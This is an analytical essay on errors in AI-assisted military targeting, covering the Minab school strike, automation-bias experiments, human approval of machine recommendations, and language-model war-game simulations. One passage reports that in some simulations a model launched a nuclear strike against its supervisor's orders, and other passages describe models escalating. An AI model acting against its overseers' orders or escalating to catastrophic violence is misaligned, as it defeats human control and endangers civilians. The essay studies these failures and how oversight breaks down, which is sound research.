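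Checking the records probably would not have taken too long. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a record with recent images, 500 records take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. These figures are invented, but the DIA and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. Commanders could also have left any unchecked fixed sites off the first day's list. Their best argument for not doing so is that surprise is most valuable on the first day, and a missile store that isn't hit then may be empty by the second. This is a good argument for striking some old targets unchecked, but a weak one for striking a building that a single new photograph would have ruled out.

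Bloomberg later reported a different failure. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster of American reporting, cites officials who said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. Maven did not flag the school. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

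If this is right, some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. This is a form of automation bias in which people rely on a machine for something it was not doing. It also resembles Belgrade, where planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Palantir's answer may be contractually correct, but bringing 179 sources together on one screen encourages users to assume that somebody has compared them.

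The CNN and Bloomberg accounts seem to conflict. CNN reports that a system warned about old data and senior commanders overrode the warning, while Bloomberg reports that staff waited for a warning that never came. The accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in a separate platform and reached only senior officers. If they appeared in Maven itself, one of the accounts must be wrong or incomplete. The difference is important because better software could fix a missing warning but would do little if commanders ignore the warnings they get.

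### Who or what was to blame?

Early reports suggested human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered common in war. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had kept for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally check a target again in the last day or two before a strike and could ask for computer vision to search for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this view, more automation would have helped, since a program could compare old and new images of every site on the list or look each one up on a public map.

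Bloomberg reported that by September investigators were listing excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. This is consistent with the earlier account of an old list, because Maven could have taken the site from the list and then ranked it. The later sources could draw on an internal investigation, but they also had some reason to share the blame with a contractor, and Palantir had reason to reject that blame.

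Reviewers may also have had too many targets to check in too little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had added hundreds of sites in the weeks before, and one person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the flow of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. The US military has an optional process, called target vetting, for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is not known whether Central Command used it.

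There were also fewer people to check targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that it was already hard to find people for the work in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The Pentagon had also cut its specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked the lack of a specialist assessment of the school to those cuts and to decisions about the team's role. This explanation has received less attention than AI, but it may be more important than it looks, because a specialist who asks which civilians live, work or study near a target has to look outside the target record. That would have been an independent check, and the school's own website might have been enough to stop the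 strike. However, nobody has shown that the specialists would have reached this site in time, with 1,000 others on the list.

These explanations mostly complement one another. The old record was necessary for the strike, because speed and misplaced trust would not have sent a missile into a school that the database listed as a school. The other failures explain why nobody caught the error. Of these, the bypassed warnings are the best supported, since CNN had three sources for them, and Maven's contribution is the least certain.

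### Baker's argument

Baker thinks the public argument about AI and Minab went wrong from the start, when Congress and the press asked whether Claude had chosen the school. Baker considers this question almost irrelevant, because language models were added to Maven late and do not detect targets or pair them with weapons. In Baker's view, the important changes were that Maven joined up the systems, shortened the time taken and reduced the number of people involved. Baker reads Clausewitz as saying that officers develop judgement through friction, because struggling with contradictory reports teaches them which ones to doubt. If an army compresses the time, the contradictions remain but "you just stop noticing" them.

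Baker also explains why organisations let this happen. Formal procedures work only because people quietly interpret them and notice exceptions. An organisation cannot admit how much it depends on this, because its authority comes from appearing to follow rules. Reformers therefore see the time people spend on judgement as waste and cut it.

The argument fits the bypassed warnings very well but the rest of the case less well. The reviewers who left the record unchanged after 2019 had years to notice a contradiction, though more time does not help much when every reviewer reads the same file. The Belgrade bombing, one of Baker's own examples, happened without Maven and with plenty of people involved.

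Baker also cites Marc Garlasco, who led the Pentagon's targeting of senior Iraqi leaders in 2003 and recommended fifty strikes, none of which killed its intended target. Baker argues that the process moved too fast for anyone to discover that the strikes were hitting the wrong places. But leaders move, and some of those strikes may have failed because the information was out of date by the time the bombs fell, in which case a slower process would have done worse. Speed helps much less against a fixed site such as a school.

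Baker is probably right about Claude, at least in the case of the school. Finding a fixed site with an old entry in a government database did not require a language model. But Baker goes too far in treating the models as a side issue in the war as a whole. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how commanders could use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder overstates Claude's role when it credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS says only that Maven helped to strike that many.

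### What did centralisation and speed add?

The original error came before the automation in both cases. Maven did not exist in 1999, and the Minab record had been wrong for about a decade when the war began. To blame automated command, a critic has to show that it made an existing error worse.

The two strikes partly support the case for centralisation. The State Department knew where the embassy was, and an analyst had recorded the changes at Minab, but neither piece of information reached the people choosing targets because it was in the wrong office or the wrong computer. A more unified system might have saved both buildings. Separately, planners treated the central database as authoritative, so information missing from it had no effect on their decisions. Linking a force's databases will remove some of these gaps, but it will also give people more reason to trust whatever the combined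 record contains.

The damage from speed is clearer. It gave commanders a reason to skip the check that their own system prompted them to make. It also increased the number of strikes that could go ahead before anyone learned from the first mistake. The military finished its initial assessment of the Minab strike within a week. By White House figures, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day and roughly 2,400 a week. CSIS says Maven increased the number of targets the military can strike in a day tenfold. At a tenth of the pace, about 240 targets would have been exposed to the same fault before the assessment was ready.

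That comparison assumes that a slower campaign would have used equally old records and that commanders would have acted on what they learned. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets came from records as old as Minab's, or how many of those records anyone has since checked.

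## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

A person still has to approve the strikes that Maven recommends, and this requirement is the usual response to concerns about machine error. It did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. But one case cannot show how well human approval works in general, because the mistaken strikes that reviewers stop rarely become public. In experiments, researchers can count both the errors that reviewers catch and the ones they miss.

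Supervisors can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission), like the staff who expected Maven to flag the school's record. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

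### Friend or enemy?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. The cadets first did five practice rounds with feedback. In the real rounds they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and in the harder ones part of the aircraft was hidden.

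After most answers, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

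| | Cadets | Young, educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the source was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the source was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

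(The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and do not explain the difference.)

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference in either group. So automation bias in these participants looks much like ordinary deference to a colleague.

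The cadets did respond to the claim that a source was well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible if the claim were true, but in the experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of what they had said about testing. The result also means that an overconfident test report or a vendor's assurance could make officers less careful.

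### How many wrong answers got through?

The switching rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the machine and so had no answer to change. If the cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, 23% of them would have been wrong before receiving any wrong advice, and another 8% would have switched to the wrong answer. About 31% would then have ended up with the machine's wrong answer. The same sum for the public gives 48% + 18% = 66%. The cadets would therefore have stopped about two-thirds of the machine's errors, and the public about one-third. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the share of errors stopped matters more than the switching rate to a force that relies on human approval.

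The figures for algorithm aversion are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But they counted every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, which seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper analyses 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would therefore count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

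### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in decision-making helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more sceptical of it. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points. But once the researchers accounted for other differences, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the case for AI training is weak.

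A simpler explanation is that the cadets could do the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap between the groups, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone guessing would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The cadets may also have tried harder, as they had volunteered for a little course credit.

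The three years between the two surveys are another problem. The researchers argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had not changed much by 2025, but that is harder to believe of university students, who make up much of the comparison group.

Errors are probably harder to catch in real supervision than in the experiment. The cadets had to give an answer before they saw the advice, while a Maven user often starts with a yellow box that the software has already drawn. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who handles fifty a day will see an error about once every four working weeks, and by then doubting the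 system may seem like a waste of time.

The design also left out errors of omission, since cadets had no chance to correct an answer when no advice came. Nobody died if a cadet got it wrong, whereas fear of killing a friendly pilot might make an officer check more carefully or make it harder to think.

### Experience, confidence and time

The public group in the West Point study came from an earlier, much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), so the two studies are not fully independent evidence. The earlier experiment had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. With that many people, the differences between kinds of advice became statistically significant, and participants were especially likely to switch their answers when the researchers said the source was well tested.

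The main finding was that people with a little background in AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least were slightly averse to AI, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners become confident before they know enough to see what they are missing.

If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters worse. Many of Maven's users must be fairly new to it, since their number doubled during 2026. But the experiment measured familiarity with AI in general, and an analyst who knows little about AI may still know very well which of one system's outputs tend to be wrong. The experiment also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

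Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier experiments in which people with little confidence in their own ability relied more on an AI, while people with a lot of confidence unfairly rejected its advice. Some participants blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and came to rely on a poor system even more. A junior analyst who wrongly disagrees with the software a few times may stop disagreeing, even when the software is wrong.

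Most research on time pressure finds that it increases automation bias, because checking the machine's output takes longer than accepting it. Horowitz and Kahn treated this as settled and did not set out to test it. The time needed depends on the check. The 72 seconds per decision implied by the reported goal for Maven would be plenty to compare an aircraft's tail with a drawing, but far too little to find out whether a building has become a school.

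### What senior officers say

There is much less evidence about the commanders who approve strikes than about cadets. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and its naval counterpart. The survey, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), was a conjoint experiment, in which officers judged hypothetical systems whose features varied so that he could work out how much each feature mattered to them.

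The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a near-equal enemy.

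Lushenko sees the results as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically, but they are better evidence of what officers think they ought to trust. An officer can say in a survey that AI needs close supervision and still approve the fortieth recommendation of the night without reading it. Lushenko also acknowledges that an officer's trust may be partly for show, because commanders set the culture in which their subordinates decide whether to use a system.

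Trust could be circular here too. Officers may trust a system more because a human supervises it, while the supervisor trusts it because so many officers do. Each would then be relying on a check that the other may not be making, much as the planners in the Belgrade case relied on the CIA.

### When the supervisor adds the error

Supervisors can also cause errors by overriding a machine's correct decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets catapulted from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle during launch, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot is to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely.

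Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and a supervisor catches a share c of its errors but also overrules a share f of its correct recommendations. The error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Review reduces errors only if f is less than ec/(1 − e). For a supervisor who catches 70% of the machine's errors, the limits are:

| How often the machine is wrong | Review helps only if the supervisor overrules fewer than |
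|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 70% of correct recommendations |
| 1 in 10 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |

If all errors are equally bad, a person finds it harder to improve on a machine as the machine gets better. But suppose a supervisor can only veto strikes, and a wrongful strike is a hundred times as bad as a missed target. For a machine that is wrong once in 100, the share of correct strikes the supervisor can veto before doing more harm than good then rises from 0.7% to about 71%. This is the best argument for keeping human approval of strikes, because even a supervisor who is poor at spotting errors can be worth having.

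The argument is weaker in air defence, where a supervisor can start an attack as well as stop one. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined data from its radar and other sensors, had correctly tracked the airliner climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was a military aircraft descending towards them.

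Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as an example of harmful algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis "correctly identified" the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. This account may be too simple, because a series of altitudes that shows a climb is not a recommendation to hold fire, and a frightened crew can misread an instrument they trust completely. Teaching crews when to rely on the system is the remedy if the problem was distrust, but a clearer display would help more if they misread the numbers.

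Either way, the people in charge added an error that was not in the radar data. A ship firing automatically might still have shot down the airliner, depending on the rules programmed into it. Teaching crews simply to trust their machines more would not be safe either. In the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, an automated system's mistake contributed to three deaths, and established practice had favoured leaving the system on its automated settings.

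### Approval and control

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They spoke at a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts. It lists none of them as a serving commander, so their warning is expert argument rather than a first-hand report from a targeting cell.

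The warning is still reasonable. By the estimate above, even the cadets would have let through about a third of the machine's errors in a task where the answer was visible on the screen. Kahn, who is much more optimistic about military AI than most of its critics, also thinks putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. The disagreement is mainly about the remedy. Kahn wants better testing, training and design, and points out that militaries can control how their people use a system far more closely than companies can control how their customers use one.

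Lushenko quotes a fuller standard from another scholar, Schwarz. A supervisor should have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, as well as prior training and time to intervene. The reviewers of the Minab record did not meet the first requirement, even before time became a problem, because their information about the target was wrong.

A careful supervisor may also be following a bad rule. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by the Lavender system were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a more attentive operator applying the same threshold would have approved many of the same targets.

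Few people argue against supervision itself. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Lushenko saying that the military and the public both think there "ought to be human oversight" of these tools. American rules have focused on weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version of the defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for software that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force.

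Another House bill, introduced in July 2026, would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not involve AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is closer to an independent check than a signature is, but a source that does not involve AI can still contain the same error. A commander who checked Maven's recommendation of the Minab school against the old target database, which people maintained largely by hand, would have found that the two agreed.

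## Do language models add errors or contain them?

Language models now summarise intelligence and draft courses of action for military staffs, including inside Maven. They could keep errors from spreading, because a model can read far more reports than an officer can and point out where reports disagree. But they could add errors if a slight change in the question changes the advice, or if many staffs rely on the same model. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises.

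### Eight nations, one model

Several later experiments build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which a single language model played eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even when the simulation began without an invasion or cyberattack.

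Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

However, a model can escalate in a game without amplifying an error. Rivera and colleagues' games did not begin with a known mistake, and a nation that arms itself while seven neighbours do the same may be acting sensibly. It helps to compare models with people, as Lamparth and colleagues did in a 2024 experiment cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

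### Does the wording matter?

Small changes in wording can produce large changes in advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a briefing on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asked each to advise the president in its own words. They scored the difference between any two answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In their calibration tests, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

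The researchers asked each of five models the same question 20 times, with the usual randomness, and compared all 190 pairs of its answers. Every model gave advice that differed in meaning from one answer to the next. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The researchers then minimised the randomness and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than randomness had.

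They also added a small error to the story, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The advice became more consistent after the misfire, whether China called for calm or pressed its claims.

Advice with a high score may still be good, since two good officers may also propose different plans. But a commander who asks only once cannot know that rewording the question slightly would have produced another plan.

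Rivera and colleagues varied their own prompts and found that the results did not change significantly. The two findings are compatible, because Rivera and colleagues measured escalation over whole games, and an average can stay steady while individual answers vary a lot.

Changing the place names in a scenario can also change how many strikes a model orders. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war among six nations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1. For each model, Drinkall set ten simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and kept everything else the same. Gemini ordered 82% more strikes on dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Llama ordered 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no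 significant difference.

The choice of model had a clear effect on strikes against purely civilian targets, but the region did not. At least one nation struck such a target in 67% of Llama's games, about a third of GPT-4o's and 17% of Gemini's. Llama averaged 3.47 of these strikes a game. That is about one action in 70 if all six nations took their full three actions on each of the 14 turns, so a short trial could easily miss them.

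The models sometimes chose to strike hospitals and refugee camps that were plainly labelled in the list of actions. The failure at Minab was different because the label itself was wrong. Even a model that never chose a target labelled as civilian could have recommended the school.

### Fifty words against escalation

If wording can change advice for the worse, it can also change it for the better. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They also tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They ran ten games for each change:

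| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to write about de-escalation before choosing an action reduced the share of games with nuclear actions from about six in ten to none. Giving it a summary of the research had little effect.

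Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the alarming behaviour is easy to reduce. But they tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation could have earned a low score by giving in. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, though more slowly.

If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a careless sentence might increase it by a similar amount. In a centralised system, where every headquarters uses the same software, one person may write that sentence for all of them, but can also correct it everywhere in an afternoon.

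### Accidents in a nuclear crisis

Payne's simulation comes closer to testing amplification because it included small errors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale that rose to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

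Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a step short of all-out nuclear war (a final nuclear warning in one, an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and an accident turned that choice into all-out war. These accidents were catastrophic because the model had already escalated so far, and they would have done far less damage lower on the escalation scale.

Opponents did little to contain such errors. After a nuclear-level action, accidental or not, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose a concession, even when losing. But the rules encouraged this, because the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression. Payne did not run matching games without the accidents, so it is hard to say how much the smaller accidents changed the games.

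GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, which is between threatening a strategic nuclear strike and giving a final warning. Claude's peak stayed at around 850 in both kinds of game.

A deadline is a bigger change than a rewording, because a player who is losing on the last turn gains nothing by waiting. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

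### A staff and its assistant

In practice, a model's advice goes to a staff, which can correct it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI running GPT-4o.

In one exercise, the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think that the first recommendation anchored the team's thinking and that the delay nearly made it lose the game.

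In the other exercise, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They moderated the model, settling on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. The scenario had not mentioned Taiwan either, and Donovan was a poor check on such gaps because it was working from the same briefing as the students.

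Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from one omission that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent. That is weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially as the students missed the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and staffs working without software also make plans that they cannot supply. The exercises do show that a flawed draft can slow a team down even after its members have noticed the flaw.

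### Many staffs, one model

Two staffs that use the same model may make different mistakes. Some of a model's errors are random and differ from one answer to the next, but others recur whenever anyone asks the same question. Asking again, or comparing answers with another headquarters that uses the same model, reveals only the random errors.

Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose ten staffs ask a model the same question, and it has a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. On average, three staffs get the wrong answer. At the lowest temperature the model always gives its most likely answer, so all ten get the right one. But if the chance of a wrong answer is 60%, lowering the temperature increases the number of misled staffs from an average of six to all ten, leaving none to disagree. (Real staffs would word their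 questions differently, so their answers would be less uniform.) Lowering the temperature reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's games, but it could also turn scattered errors into a shared error, with the same larger worst case as a shared map.

A force could protect itself by giving its staffs different models, if those models make different mistakes. The crisis simulations offer only indirect evidence on this. Drinkall's three models differed widely in how often they struck civilian targets, but not significantly in how often they struck dual-use ones, averaging between 14.8 and 17.4 such strikes a game. Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that found large differences among seven models tested on 66,000 pairs of questions and answers. For instance, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

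These averages cannot show whether two models fail on the same questions. A force would need to know what share of one model's errors another model repeats. If the share is 80%, the second model can catch at most 20% of the first one's errors, even if two very different companies made the models.

Errors may also last longer if the same software recommends an action and then assesses the result. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that such a loop can become "self-referential" and propagate its own errors. They offer an argument rather than data, but Igloo White had a similar problem when its sensors both guided strikes and supplied estimates of enemy traffic.

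### When a coordinator checks the work

Some of the best evidence that centralisation can contain errors comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. The study tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in steps. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same computing budget for each structure. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their answers together. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated one another. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

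Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This does not mean that the teams failed 17 times or four times as often as a single agent. The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The effect on finished tasks was much smaller:

| Structure | Amplification in the agents' work | Tasks completed | Failures compared with one agent |
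|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the average completion rates. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for amplification across whole tasks. On these averages, a central coordinator prevented most of the damage that independent teams did, but so did a debate among equals, and neither did much better than one agent working alone. This is better evidence for checking than for centralisation. The independent teams are also a poor stand-in for dispersed military units, which can usually talk to one another.

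*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theory of why a coordinator helps. Suppose n agents each handle part of a task, each has the same small chance of making an error, and one uncaught error ruins the result. Without checks, the team fails up to n times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the team fails up to n(1 − d) times as often as one agent. A coordinator of four agents would have to catch about three-quarters of their errors just to bring the team's failure rate down to that of one agent.

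The figure of 17.2 should also be treated with caution under this theory, since Kim and colleagues' main experiments used at most four agents and amplification on this definition could not exceed four. The theory also assumes that the agents err independently. If the agents and the coordinator all read the same wrong target record, d is close to zero for that error.

Coordinators caught some errors better than others in Kim and colleagues' tests. Single agents left out information they needed in 16–25% of cases, compared with about 8% for centralised teams. Errors that built up through rounding or unit conversion fell much less, from 21–24% in single agents to 18% in centralised teams, and rose to 26% in hybrid teams. A coordinator may therefore be more useful for noticing omissions in a report than for checking a long calculation.

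### From office work to war

The value of a coordinator also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, centralised teams scored 50% lower than a single agent and independent teams scored 70% lower. Assessing several sources of intelligence resembles the financial task, while scheduling a river crossing is closer to the planning task. A headquarters might therefore benefit from a team of agents in its intelligence section but do better with a single agent in its planning section.

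War differs from all of these tasks in ways that probably make a coordinator less effective. The benchmarks had correct answers, the agents could usually reach the evidence needed to find them, and no adversary was planting false documents for every agent to find. The scores also counted each failure equally, whereas one wrongful strike may matter more than a hundred slow reports. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so every message between agents left less for reasoning, a trade-off that a military could avoid by buying more computing power.

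Mixing models did not clearly help either. Among 13 mixed teams tested on a web-research benchmark, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. The decentralised ones gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger model. These are overall scores, so a mixed team might still have caught some errors that a uniform team would have missed.

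Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on newer models, but only on that same web-research benchmark, where they predicted the relative ranking of the structures reasonably well. Their most robust result is that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that a coordinator will help less as models improve.

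## Does more automation reduce the errors?

Supporters of automation can respond to many of these failures by proposing more of it. Reviewers looked at the school in Minab several times without correcting its record. A program could compare every target record with fresh satellite images each night, and fatigue would not affect its accuracy.

Automation could also give analysts more time to think. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, cutting gathering time by a tenth would roughly quadruple the time for analysis. People could never examine all the available images anyway. In 2022, a single analyst would have needed 85 years to review one day's images from one satellite company, Maxar.

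Some people who worked on Maven go further and say that AI would have saved particular lives. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, which did not involve Maven, killed ten civilians. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a Maven team member who blamed the deaths on delays in putting AI on drone cameras. Nobody can test that claim now, but another military task shows that automation can prevent fatal mistakes.

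### Keeping fighters out of the ground

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn can crash into the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began fielding an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

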